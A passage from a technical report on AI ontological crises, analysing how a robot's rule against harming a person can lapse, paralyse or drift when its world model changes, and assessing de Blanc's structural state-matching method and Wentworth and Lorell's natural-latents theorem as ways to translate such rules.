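As de Blanc points out, an agent whose goal has lost its meaning must resolve the crisis before it can plan, but a robot can keep planning when only a prohibition has lost its meaning.

Suppose the robot has adopted a model without persons. It still gives a probability of one in a million to its old hypotheses, in which persons are basic objects. Its rule forbids any action whose chance of violating a person's boundary is greater than one in a thousand. When the rule looks for persons in the new hypotheses, it finds none and counts no violations. The robot therefore calculates:

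chance of violation = 0.000001 × (chance if the old hypotheses are true) + 0.999999 × 0

Even if an action is certain to injure Ada under the old hypotheses, the calculated probability of injury is one in a million, a thousand times below the limit, so the prohibition allows every action.

The rule weakens long before it fails completely. As the robot loses confidence in the old hypotheses, the rule allows actions that those hypotheses describe as more and more dangerous:

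| Probability of the hypotheses that contain persons | Highest chance of violation the rule allows, if those hypotheses are true |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

Now suppose that instead of a prohibition, the robot has the goal of making persons as safe as possible, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every plan scores 0 under hypotheses without persons. Under the old hypotheses, one plan scores 90 and another scores 20, so their expected scores are 0.00009 and 0.00002. The difference is tiny, but nothing else separates the plans, so the robot chooses the first one entirely because of hypotheses that it considers almost certainly false.

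The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a related worry, that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes could dominate moral decisions. The robot's stakes need not be enormous, because the likely hypotheses all give both plans the same score and cancel out. Since a maximiser compares plans with one another, the small difference that remains can decide its choice. A small enough number has no effect on a prohibition, though, because a prohibition compares each plan with a fixed limit.

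Lowering the limit to zero would make the one-in-a-million hypotheses count again. But almost every action has some tiny chance of hurting someone, so the robot could do very little. The old hypotheses would also be a poor guide to protecting Ada. They can explain the new evidence only in some contrived way, like the giant computer in AIXI-atomic's universe, and the persons they contain might not be where Ada is.

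Any limit above zero also causes problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds that agents that ignore possibilities below some probability treat a small risk and a much smaller one as equal. They also act differently depending on how someone describes the world. A limit on the risk of each action has a similar weakness. If the robot checks ten steps of a plan separately and each has a 0.05% chance of injuring Ada, every step is within the 0.1% limit, but the whole plan has a risk of about 0.5%.

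In this example, the prohibition fails because its terms refer to nothing. It could also fail because they refer to too much or to the wrong thing. Arbital, de Blanc and Pärnpuu all write about goals, so the following division into vacuous satisfaction, paralysis and drift extrapolates from their work and is not an established classification.

### Vacuous satisfaction

If a prohibition's terms refer to nothing, it forbids nothing and is vacuously satisfied. For example, any robot satisfies a prohibition on injuring unicorns, because there are no unicorns.

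The visible sign is that the robot stops rejecting plans. Last week it rejected the shortest route to the kitchen because Ada was in the way, and this week it takes that route. No one can detect this from the log of violations, which would also be empty if the robot were protecting her perfectly. Someone would have to notice that the robot no longer rejects any plans. The robot may even seem to have improved, since it finishes its errands sooner.

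Sometimes a rule should lapse. Pärnpuu uses the term "warrantless goals" for goals that rest on a mistake, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. A rule against waking that sister should forbid nothing once the robot learns that she doesn't exist. The programmers could make the robot stop with an error whenever a rule refers to nothing, but it would then stop in the imaginary sister's case as well as in Ada's.

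The observations left to explain do not conclusively distinguish the two cases. The robot still hears a voice and finds a warm chair, and something in its new model has to account for them. But the same is true of Pärnpuu's other example, a medieval machine that tries to eradicate disease by killing witches. After the machine stopped believing in witches, the diseases would still be there and would still need an explanation.

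Pärnpuu reproduces a table in which Stuart Armstrong ranks ontological crises by danger. Armstrong rates the danger as low when an AI's goal becomes so scrambled that the AI can no longer influence whether it succeeds. The closest equivalent for a prohibition is vacuous satisfaction, because nothing the robot does can then affect whether it complies. A low rating would be a mistake here, because the robot still has its errands and every means of carrying them out.

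### Paralysis

A prohibition can also forbid far too much. If the robot's new model consists of particles, the obvious translation of "do not cross Ada's boundary" is "do not cause any particle to pass through her skin". The robot's motors warm the air, which warms Ada. Its lamp sends light into her eyes, and its movements change the air she breathes. Even standing still would break the rule, because a stationary robot gives off heat. If every option breaks the rule, what the robot does next depends on how its programmers handled an empty list of permitted actions.

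Political philosophers know this difficulty from property rights. The economist David Friedman asked how to define these rights given what he called "trespass by single photons and single molecules of carbon dioxide". The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* discusses his question in connection with the right not to suffer physical harm. In another of Friedman's examples, which Econlib (2014) quotes, firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's house violates the neighbour's rights. Switching on a lamp at home also sends photons next door, but hardly anyone would call that a violation.

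A court has faced the same problem. In *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co* (1959), the Supreme Court of Oregon heard the case of landowners whose cattle had been poisoned by fluorides from an aluminium plant. The plant released about 800 pounds of fluorides a day, in particles too small to see. The company argued that a trespass required a direct entry onto the land, and that invisible particles were at most a nuisance, which would have limited the damages to two years instead of six.

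The court replied that modern physics had changed the concept of a "thing", and that it would rather consider an object's energy or force than its size. In this report's terms, it rebound the word "trespass" by defining it as any intrusion on the owner's protected interest in exclusive possession, whether by visible matter, invisible matter or energy.

Under the new definition alone, anyone whose lamp shone onto a neighbour's land would have been a trespasser. The court avoided this by excluding intrusions too trifling for the law to consider, and said that a grain of sand or diffuse light would not ordinarily count. It set no fixed threshold. Light from a powerful lens could be a trespass if it set fire to a neighbour's property, and the court said that judges must consider both the intrusion and the interest that the law protects. Judges could do this because they knew what the rule was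 for. A robot that has only the words "no particle may pass" could not, because those words don't state what interest the rule protects.

A paralyzed robot stops, or refuses to do things that are obviously harmless. Somebody will notice quickly, so this is the easiest failure to detect, though it could still hurt Ada if she relies on the robot to bring her medicine. The repair may be more dangerous. If the programmers raise the limit until the robot starts moving again, they will have chosen it to suit the robot's errands rather than Ada's health. For example, a limit on particle size would have let the fluorides through.

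### Drift

When a term drifts, it comes to refer to something similar to what it used to mean. The rule still forbids some actions, usually the right ones.

Suppose the robot has always found Ada with a camera, and its new model represents her image, a patch of skin colour with a certain outline, as a stable object. In daylight, avoiding the image also keeps the robot away from Ada. But if someone hangs a mirror in the corridor, the robot avoids her reflection and may back into Ada herself. When the light goes out, the image disappears and the rule no longer constrains the robot.

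The term could also come to refer to a legal record. A hospital's AI might identify persons by their entries in a register and read their decisions from the forms on file. It would then refuse to operate on Ada without a signed form, as it should. But if she signed one last month and told a nurse this morning that she had changed her mind, the AI would still count the operation as permitted. It would also fail to protect a visitor with no entry in the register, and it might go on protecting a dead person's entry indefinitely.

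Drift shows up as refusals and permissions that make sense for an image or a record but not for a person. For example, a robot might refuse to brush against a photograph of Ada. These signs appear only when protecting the substitute requires different behavior from protecting the person, which may be rare. Counting refusals would probably not reveal the problem, because the total could stay about the same. Armstrong gives the highest danger rating to a similar case, in which a goal survives with a lot of noise added, because the change is difficult to detect.

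## Matching old and new states by their structure

Pärnpuu says de Blanc was the first to define the ontology identification problem. De Blanc also proposed a way to solve it in simple cases. His method compares how the old and new models behave and matches the states that play the same part in each. It uses no information about what the states mean.

### Models as tables of probabilities

The method applies to what de Blanc calls finite state models, which are world models with a fixed number of hidden states. Chance may affect both the result of an action and the sensor reading.

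Each action has a transition matrix, *T*. Its columns stand for the states the agent may start from and its rows for the states it may reach, so every column adds up to 1. In the robot's old model of the corridor, the matrix for "move right" is:

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

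An output matrix, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. In the old corridor, for example, cells 2 and 3 produce "in between" with probability 1. De Blanc assumes that the old and new models have the same actions and sensor readings, since these depend on the agent's body, not its beliefs. The subscript 0 marks the old model's matrices, and 1 marks the new model's.

### What makes a good map

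De Blanc translates a utility function with a map, φ, that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. For example, a new cell can count as half one old cell and half another. If *U* is the utility function on the old states, the translated function, *U*∘φ, gives each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities. A prohibition can be translated the same way if we write 1 for a forbidden state and 0 for a permitted one.

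De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models. The labels on the states are irrelevant.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they are identical apart from their labels, φ should be an isomorphism. It should then pair the states one to one and preserve every transition and sensor reading.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

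De Blanc concedes that the requirement about identical models may look pointless, because an agent would have no reason to switch between them. It matters as a special case of the requirement about similar models, which he expects to apply widely. He argues that the old and new models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. This argument is reasonable for a corridor that gains a cell. It is less convincing for the robot that replaced Ada with a chart of blocked cells, because the chart resembles the old model only where both predict obstructions.

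To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc borrows bisimulation from computer science. As *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains, two states are bisimilar if nobody could tell them apart by how the system behaves from then on. Exact bisimulation is fragile because slight changes in a model's numbers can completely change which states count as equivalent (*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, 2012). De Blanc's measure allows for degrees because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to record how much the two models' predictions differ.

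The calculation needs a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it may not be a true inverse of φ. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the robot translates its state into the old model with φ, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. Written as matrices, which apply from right to left, this prediction is φ⁻¹*T*₀φ, and it should be close to *T*₁. The sensor readings should agree too, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁. The same conditions apply in the other direction. De Blanc chooses the pair of maps that minimises the total error:

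Σ *D*(*T*₁‖φ⁻¹*T*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₁‖*A*₀φ) + Σ *D*(*T*₀‖φ*T*₁φ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀‖*A*₁φ⁻¹)

Each Σ adds up the results for all the actions, and *D* adds up the divergences of a matrix's columns. (The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. The version here follows his explanation in words.)

### The corridor experiment

De Blanc tested the method on the corridor that grows from four cells to five. His program started with random maps, made small changes and kept those that reduced the error, a procedure called hill climbing. Hill climbing can get stuck at a map that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. It found several such maps, and de Blanc reported the best result of ten runs. Here is φ, with the new cells lettered A to E as before:

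| φ | From A | From B | From C | From D | From E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| To 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| To 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

And here is the map back:

| φ⁻¹ | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| To B | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| To C | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| To D | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
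| To E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. De Blanc's agent has the goal of standing at the right end. Its translated utility is 1 in E and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

Some error remains. Suppose the robot is in B and moves right, which should take it to C. φ maps B to old cell 2, the old model moves the robot to cell 3, and φ⁻¹ maps cell 3 to C with probability only 0.283. This prediction adds 1.82 bits to the total error, which is 9.93 bits for this pair of maps. No pair of maps could reduce the total to zero, because four old cells cannot exactly represent five new ones.

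De Blanc remarks that a round trip from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is fair for the old cells. Cells 1 and 4 return to themselves almost every time, and cells 2 and 3 do so with probabilities of 0.851 and 0.856. (The paper also gives old cell 3 a probability of 0.137 of returning as cell 1. This must be an error for about 0.001, since the column would otherwise exceed 1.) The new cells return to themselves less reliably. B and D do so with a probability of 0.715, and C with a probability of only 0.276. C is more likely to return as B (0.360) or D (0.355) than as itself. So the information is least reliable in the middle of the corridor, where Ada may be sitting.

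### From a ban to a probability

The rule "do not enter cell 3" sorted the old cells into one forbidden cell and three permitted ones. After translation, it gives each new cell a number. The table also shows what would have happened if Ada had sat in cell 2, which is the mirror image of cell 3:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Ban on old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

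The robot cannot half enter a cell, so its programmers need a cut-off. Suppose they close every cell with a number of at least 0.5. The ban on cell 3 then closes D and leaves C open. If Ada is in the third cell from the left, the robot may drive into her. The ban on cell 2 closes both B and C.

Nothing in the corridor justifies this difference, because both models stay the same if we turn the corridor round and exchange "left" and "right". The difference comes from where the search happened to stop. A map that splits C exactly in half, with a suitable φ⁻¹, has a total error of 9.80 bits, slightly lower than de Blanc's result. Moving its split from 0.500 to 0.503 raises the error by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, so a hill-climbing program gains almost nothing by choosing one over the other. Even if an exact search gave C a number of 0.5, Ada's safety would still depend on whether the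 programmers had written "at least 0.5" or "more than 0.5".

The same noise doesn't harm a goal. An agent that wanted to stand in old cell 3 would go to D, which scores 1, whether C scored 0.496 or 0.503.

The programmers could take the cautious option and lower the cut-off to 0.1, which closes both C and D wherever the search stops. But a very low cut-off can also pick up stray values. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ gives old cell 2 a 0.014 chance of being A, although the error is smaller when that chance is zero. If φ contained stray values of this size, a cut-off of 0.001 would close cells that have nothing to do with Ada. Anyone can pick a sensible cut-off for a five-cell corridor by looking at the numbers, but nobody could check the choice this way in a model with millions of states.

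Another option is to replace the ban with a penalty proportional to the number. The penalty for entering C would then be about half the penalty for entering D, and a sufficiently valuable errand would justify entering either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility maximisation, the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, may have difficulty accommodating absolute moral constraints. The penalty illustrates this difficulty, because a constraint that a valuable errand can outweigh is not absolute.

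The numbers for the ban on cell 3, including the 0.496 for C, describe which old cell a robot in a given new cell would be in if the old model were still in use. They use no evidence about Ada, so 0.496 is not the probability that she is in C. They also add up to 1.496, while probabilities for her location would add up to 1 because she is in only one place. If she is in C, the translation is backwards, since it closes D with certainty and C only in part, and any cut-off that protects her cell also closes D.

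### Ada and Ben

In the corridor case, the programmers can at least tell from a number near 0.5 that the translation is doubtful. In other cases, the method can choose the wrong person without any sign of doubt.

Suppose a robot works in two rooms that look the same to its sensors. Ada sleeps in one and Ben in the other. The robot can stay where it is or go through the door to the other room, but its programmers don't allow it in Ada's room at night. It then adopts a new model that also has two rooms, X and Y. Room X is in fact Ada's.

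The correct map sends X to Ada's room and Y to Ben's, and has an error of 0. The map that swaps them also has an error of 0, because every prediction made with it is correct. If the robot is in X, for example, the swapped map gives Ben's room. The old model predicts that going through the door leads to Ada's room, and the map translates this back as Y, which is correct. A map that divided each room equally between Ada and Ben would have an error of 8 bits, so the program avoids it. From random starting points, the program is equally likely to end at the correct map or the swapped one, so half the time the robot will keep out of Ben's room and go into Ada's.

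This follows from de Blanc's requirement that labels, such as "Ada's room", be irrelevant. If swapping two labels leaves every transition and sensor reading in the old model unchanged, no method that meets the requirement can determine which of them the programmers cared about.

Real people differ in ways this example leaves out. Ada's door may be heavier than Ben's, or she may get up earlier. A detailed model would include such differences, so exact ties will be rare. But near ties can still mislead a program that searches imperfectly, and robotics researchers have met this problem in practice.

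Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, trained a simulated robot to imitate another with a different body. Their method uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between situations within each robot's own world and looks for a matching that preserves them. They proved that when the two worlds have the same structure, this recovers the best behaviour only up to isometries, which are transformations that leave all the distances unchanged, such as reversing direction. After a single demonstration by a running "cheetah", a simulated "walker" learned to run forwards or backwards, depending on the random seed. They suggest trying several seeds to find the right behaviour. This works if somebody can see which way the walker is going, but for Ada's robot, somebody would have to know which room was hers.

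*Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes the same fault in a method that is closer to de Blanc's and learns to match two robots by how they move. Given two recorded movements by each robot, the method can pair each movement with the wrong one, or match both of the first robot's movements to one of the second's, and still have zero error.

### Adding a few known pairs

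More evidence can rule out some wrong maps. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) defines the set of all maps between two models that preserve the dynamics and the best behaviour for a task. A map that works for several tasks must be in the set for each, so adding tasks is likely to leave fewer candidates. A task that only makes sense in Ada's room could help rule out the wrong map. But a task such as "sweep both rooms" involves Ada's room and Ben's in the same way, so it would leave both maps in the set however often the robot performed it.

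A more direct remedy is to tell the program which new states match a few of the old ones. If the robot knows when it changes models that it is in Ada's room, and that the new model places it in X, the swapped map is no longer possible. De Blanc's formula has no term for such facts, but one could fix the relevant entry of φ before the search begins. This gives up his first requirement in its strict form, since the label "Ada's room" now affects the result.

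Known pairs need not describe the whole state. Wang and colleagues asked people to judge only a simple feature, such as whether a four-legged robot and a five-legged one were in the same place, because nobody could easily say which joint angles corresponded. Their method matched the robots more accurately than the earlier method. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a method that uses partial correspondences when they are available. For Ada, a few recorded moments when the programmers knew where she was might serve the same purpose.

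Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, used structure to match the internal representations of image models with those of language models, without using any known pairs of pictures and captions. Their program groups each model's representations into clusters, matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another, and then refines the match. They measured the share of wrong candidates that ranked closer than the right one. Guessing gives 50%, and their method averaged 15.4% over 21 pairs of models. When the pictures and captions came from different collections, so that no true pairs existed, the figure was 23.6%.

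Two models that share no labels can still share enough structure for a program to match them, which supports de Blanc's basic idea on a far larger scale than his corridor. But the match is coarse. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with their captions, scores 0.06% on the same measure. Schnaus and colleagues found that broad categories and types of scene matched well, but fine details often did not. A match of this quality might find the part of a new model that represents people, but telling Ada from Ben depends on fine details, where the method is weakest.

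Known pairs help here as well. With 20 of them, the program equalled or beat five of seven rival methods that had 1,000. Knowing whether a match has worked is harder. The models that matched well had similar geometry, but the usual measures of similarity require known pairs. Schnaus and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data whether two models are similar enough to match. A robot without any pairs could therefore translate Ada's rule and have no good way of knowing whether to trust the result.

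### Distinctions that prediction does not need

De Blanc's formula measures only how well the models predict each other. It has no term for utility or for what is forbidden, so it gives no special weight to the distinctions that a rule depends on.

Suppose the robot may enter Ada's room if it knocks and she lets it in, but may not barge in. For simplicity, assume she always answers a knock. The old model has three states: in the hall, in her room with permission, and in her room without it. The robot's sensors detect only whether it is in the hall or in the room, and its next move from the room takes it back to the hall whether or not it had permission. The new model therefore needs only two states, "hall" and "room", to predict the sensor readings just as well.

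The best φ splits "room" equally between the two old states, which gives an error of 2 bits. The ban on entering without permission becomes a value of 0.5 for "room", however the robot got in. Whatever cut-off the programmers choose, the new rule either allows the robot to enter without permission or keeps it out even when Ada has invited it. The 2-bit error shows that the new model has lost a distinction, but not how important that distinction was. The error would be the same if the old states had instead recorded whether the robot entered humming or in silence.

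*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* suggests a partial remedy, because when a process includes rewards, bisimilar states must have the same rewards as well as the same behaviour. If the robot treated its prohibitions like rewards while it was still choosing a new model, it would not merge a permitted state with a forbidden one. This does not help a robot that has already switched models, because no map can restore a distinction that the new states do not contain.

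The loss can be much greater if a program changes the models and the map at the same time. *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (2020) presents a method that trains neural networks to translate between two robots and checks the translation against a model of how the second robot moves. The researchers train that model beforehand and keep it fixed. Otherwise, the networks could learn to turn every state into zero and predict that zero always follows zero, which would pass the check perfectly but lose all information about the states. De Blanc's method avoids this problem because both of his models stay fixed during the search. A robot that kept learning while it translated Ada's rule would need a similar precaution.

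### The limits de Blanc gives

De Blanc presents the method as a starting point and calls it ad hoc. It works only for finite state models, and he says it is computationally intractable for large ones. In the corridor example, φ has 20 entries. A model that records only whether each of 30 lamps is on or off has about a billion states, and a map between two models of that size would have more than 10¹⁸ entries.

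He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors are replaced, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if a model is continuous. For example, if the robot's new model of Ada's corridor divided each second into ten steps, one "move right" in the old model would correspond to ten actions in the new one, and the formula would have no single step to compare it with. Comparing single steps can also let small errors add up over a long sequence. Wang and colleagues observed this in the learned method they set out to improve, and they reduced the problem by checking ten steps at a time.

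De Blanc suggests that programmers could describe a family of possible ontologies in advance and write the utility function for one of them. A program would then translate it into all the others before anyone switched the agent on, so the agent would not have to work out the translation during a crisis. People could also inspect a translated prohibition before the robot acted on it. The prohibition protects Ada only if the model that the robot eventually adopts belongs to the family.

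He leaves some philosophical questions open, including whether to separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about which state the world is in. One could instead build a single large model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent extend them to the rest. He also recommends studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

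He leaves to others the practical task of efficiently finding maps between larger ontologies that have internal structure. A model of a house, for example, contains rooms, people and furniture, and matching every possible arrangement of them one by one would be wasteful. A robot might match the parts instead, beginning with latent variables that its old and new models both use to explain the same observations.

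## Concepts that both models are bound to share

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed itself. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that latent variables of one kind survive a change of model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but explain them differently, and ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent variable determines the value of hers. For a robot that replaces its world model, Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one. De Blanc's structural matching could confuse Ada with Ben, but this approach connects the models through what they both predict, so it distinguishes the two people as long as the observations distinguish them.

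### Mediation and redundancy

The theory needs at least two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Both models must give the same probability to every combination of the observations' values, but they may differ in everything else.

A latent **mediates** between the observations if they are independent once you know its value. Suppose someone rolls a die that may be loaded. A run of sixes makes another six more likely, because it is evidence that the die is loaded towards six. But if you already know exactly how the die is loaded, the earlier rolls don't help you predict the next one, so the die's bias mediates between the rolls.

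A latent is **redundant** if you can work out its value from either observation alone. In a photograph of a red bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame shows the colour.

A **natural latent** is both redundant and mediating. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The temperature is redundant because you can measure it from any chunk of the gas. It also mediates, because the molecules move so chaotically that once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help you predict the details of a distant one.

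Most real examples meet these conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the mutual information that remains between the observations once you know the latent. The redundancy error is the entropy that remains in the latent once you know one observation, using the observation that leaves more.

### Why the translation must exist

The central result is that a mediating latent determines any redundant latent. Suppose the old model has the concept of temperature, and the new model has an unfamiliar latent that mediates between two chunks of gas. Given the value of that latent, the chunks are independent, so the temperatures you work out from them must be independent of each other. But these are always the same number, and a number can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Each value of the new latent therefore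 allows only one temperature.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the new latent may leave some uncertainty about the old one, up to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

When Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, the translatability theorem shows that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part follows from the central result. For the "only if" part, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since nobody who knows *X*₁ can learn more about it from *X*₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁ alone. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so hers must also be a function of *X*₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

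The central result is enough for a prohibition. It requires the old term to be redundant and the new model's latent to mediate, but the old term doesn't have to mediate. Programmers can therefore test a term before the new model exists, provided they know which observations any new model will have to explain. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use a similar test to identify which of their concepts are likely to carry over into future theories.

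The paper illustrates the errors with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch will almost always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, roughly a third of the bound.

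### Testing Ada's constraint

The example below applies Wentworth and Lorell's conditions to bodies and consent, which they do not discuss. Its numbers are invented.

One such concept is whose body a piece of tissue belongs to. If a laboratory takes two samples from a patient, Ada, the DNA in either one identifies her. Any model that fully explains why the sequences match must therefore contain something that determines whose they are. This part of the constraint seems likely to survive, but the theorem protects only the concept "has Ada's DNA", which differs slightly from "belongs to Ada's body". Ada's identical twin has almost the same DNA. A kidney transplanted into Ada keeps its donor's DNA, though most people would say that it now belongs to her body, so someone still has to decide how the constraint applies to it.

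The theorem is less useful for the exact position of her skin. Suppose her arm is equally likely to be folded or stretched out. A patch of skin on her back doesn't show which, so the redundancy error is 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees only that the new model leaves at most 2 bits of uncertainty about the arm, which is useless because there was only 1 bit to begin with.

A different choice of observations can help. Wentworth and Lorell advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500, because their bounds get worse as the number of observations grows. One could likewise divide Ada's skin into squares like a chessboard's and treat the white squares as one observation and the black squares as the other. Either set shows roughly where the whole surface is. But the position of the skin inside a black square is only a guess from the white squares around it, and a needle is much narrower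 than a square. The concept that passes the test is accurate enough to stop the robot bumping into Ada, but perhaps not for surgery.

Consent is the hardest part. A patch of skin reveals nothing about whether Ada has agreed to an operation, so her body does not encode her decision redundantly, though her behaviour may reveal it. Suppose her decision is equally likely to be yes or no, and that a nod and a spoken answer each match it 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. Her decision mediates exactly between the two signals, but each signal alone leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about it. The bound is 0.57 bits, more than half of the one bit in her decision.

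More signals would reduce the error. If Ada gave ten signals of the same quality, and the programmers treated them as two groups of five, each group would leave an error of about 0.007 bits and the bound would be 0.014 bits. A designer could therefore make consent easier to translate by asking for it in several ways, as long as the mistakes were independent. If Ada misheard the question, all ten signals would misrepresent what she wants in the same way.

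Written records have a similar weakness. If the hospital copies Ada's signed form into three databases, any copy shows what she signed, so the form's contents are almost perfectly redundant. But the theorem would then guarantee only that "Ada has a signed form on file" can be translated, and that statement can stay true after she changes her mind.

What counts as consent also depends on custom. *A visual guide to natural latents* says that a stranger can learn the difference between tulips and sunflowers from a few plants, but someone without the cultural background would not learn what was polite in Victorian society from a few examples. Some signs of consent, such as holding out an arm for an injection, are similarly hard to learn without that background. The guide adds that a latent is natural only relative to a set of data. If someone painted every tulip blue, a model that recognised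 tulips by their red flowers would have to change.

### When the predictions change

Requiring both models to make the same predictions is awkward, because an agent often changes models to get better predictions, as the robot in the corridor did.

The two models need to agree only on the chosen observations. A new theory of particles would probably make the same predictions as the old one about whether two tissue samples match, even if the theories differed greatly about a particle accelerator. But the new model must predict the chosen observations. The robot that replaced Ada with a chart of blocked cells predicts nothing about tissue, so the theorem does not apply to it.

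*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that two models can make nearly identical predictions, at least as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, without having nearly identical natural latents. For example, someone might send a message of a million random bits through a channel. One agent is almost certain that the message will arrive intact, and another is almost certain that the output will be unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

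The agents' predictions diverge by only about 50 bits, whichever agent one treats as correct. For the first agent, the whole message is a natural latent, because either end of the channel reveals it. For the second, the ends share no information, so the natural latent is empty. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

Fifty bits is as much evidence as correctly predicting 50 tosses of a fair coin, so a short experiment could turn one agent's model into the other's. A commenter on the post asked whether this is a fault. A decisive experiment on the brain may need only a few bits to describe and can rightly change how researchers divide the brain into parts. If the commenter is right, no improvement to the theorem will make every concept safe, because some concepts *should* disappear after a little evidence.

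As a partial repair, the post constructs a particular natural latent for each agent by drawing a new value for each observation, given the others. In the example, the agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. The construction also works in general, but the bound gets worse as the number of observations grows.

### Finding and trusting the translation

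Even when the models agree, there may be nothing useful to translate. Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be known with certainty from either one, and the observations are independent given that quantity. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* warns that even a reasonable approximation may not exist.

If a translation exists, the theorem gives no method for finding it. For example, the new model's latent might be the complete state of every molecule in one chunk of gas. The temperature is a function of that state, but the model does not specify how to calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents.

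In the bar of the post's title, a customer in a foreign country points at another patron's drink and asks for one of those. One example is enough, although nobody has defined the drink, because the customer and the bartender already sort drinks in the same way. The post replaces probabilities with the lengths of the shortest programs that reproduce the data, and proves that for any two natural latents of this kind, a short program converts one into the other. This is a stronger result than proving that some conversion function exists. However, no general procedure can find the shortest program for given data, and a short conversion program might take a very long time to run.

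The error is also an average over situations, so its size is easy to misread. A bound of 0.01 bits could mean a tiny uncertainty in every situation, or a full bit of uncertainty in 1% of situations and none in the rest. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low remaining entropy may not imply other senses of "determined".

The uneven case is dangerous for a robot that searches for the most efficient plan. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, ten of which would violate Ada's boundary, and the translated rule is no better than a coin toss for those ten. The rule will wrongly permit about five. If cutting through the boundary saves time, the robot will probably choose one of those five, even though the rule gives the correct answer for more than 99% of the plans.

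In image recognition, agreement between people and AI breaks down under this kind of pressure. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, ordinary image classifiers agree with people about natural photographs. But someone can deliberately alter a picture of an apple, in ways people barely notice, and make a classifier confidently report a toaster. The post says researchers made classifiers much harder to fool by requiring consistent answers at several resolutions. The changes that still fooled them made sense to people, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. So better training can bring an AI's concept closer to the human one, but testing it only on ordinary pictures would not have revealed the problem.

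### Extensions in 2026

Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition is strict, because each observation must determine the latent's value almost completely. A looser condition allows the latent to contain random noise and requires only that, once either observation is known, the latent doesn't help predict the other. Latents that meet the strict condition are called deterministic, and those that meet the looser one are called stochastic. Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data.

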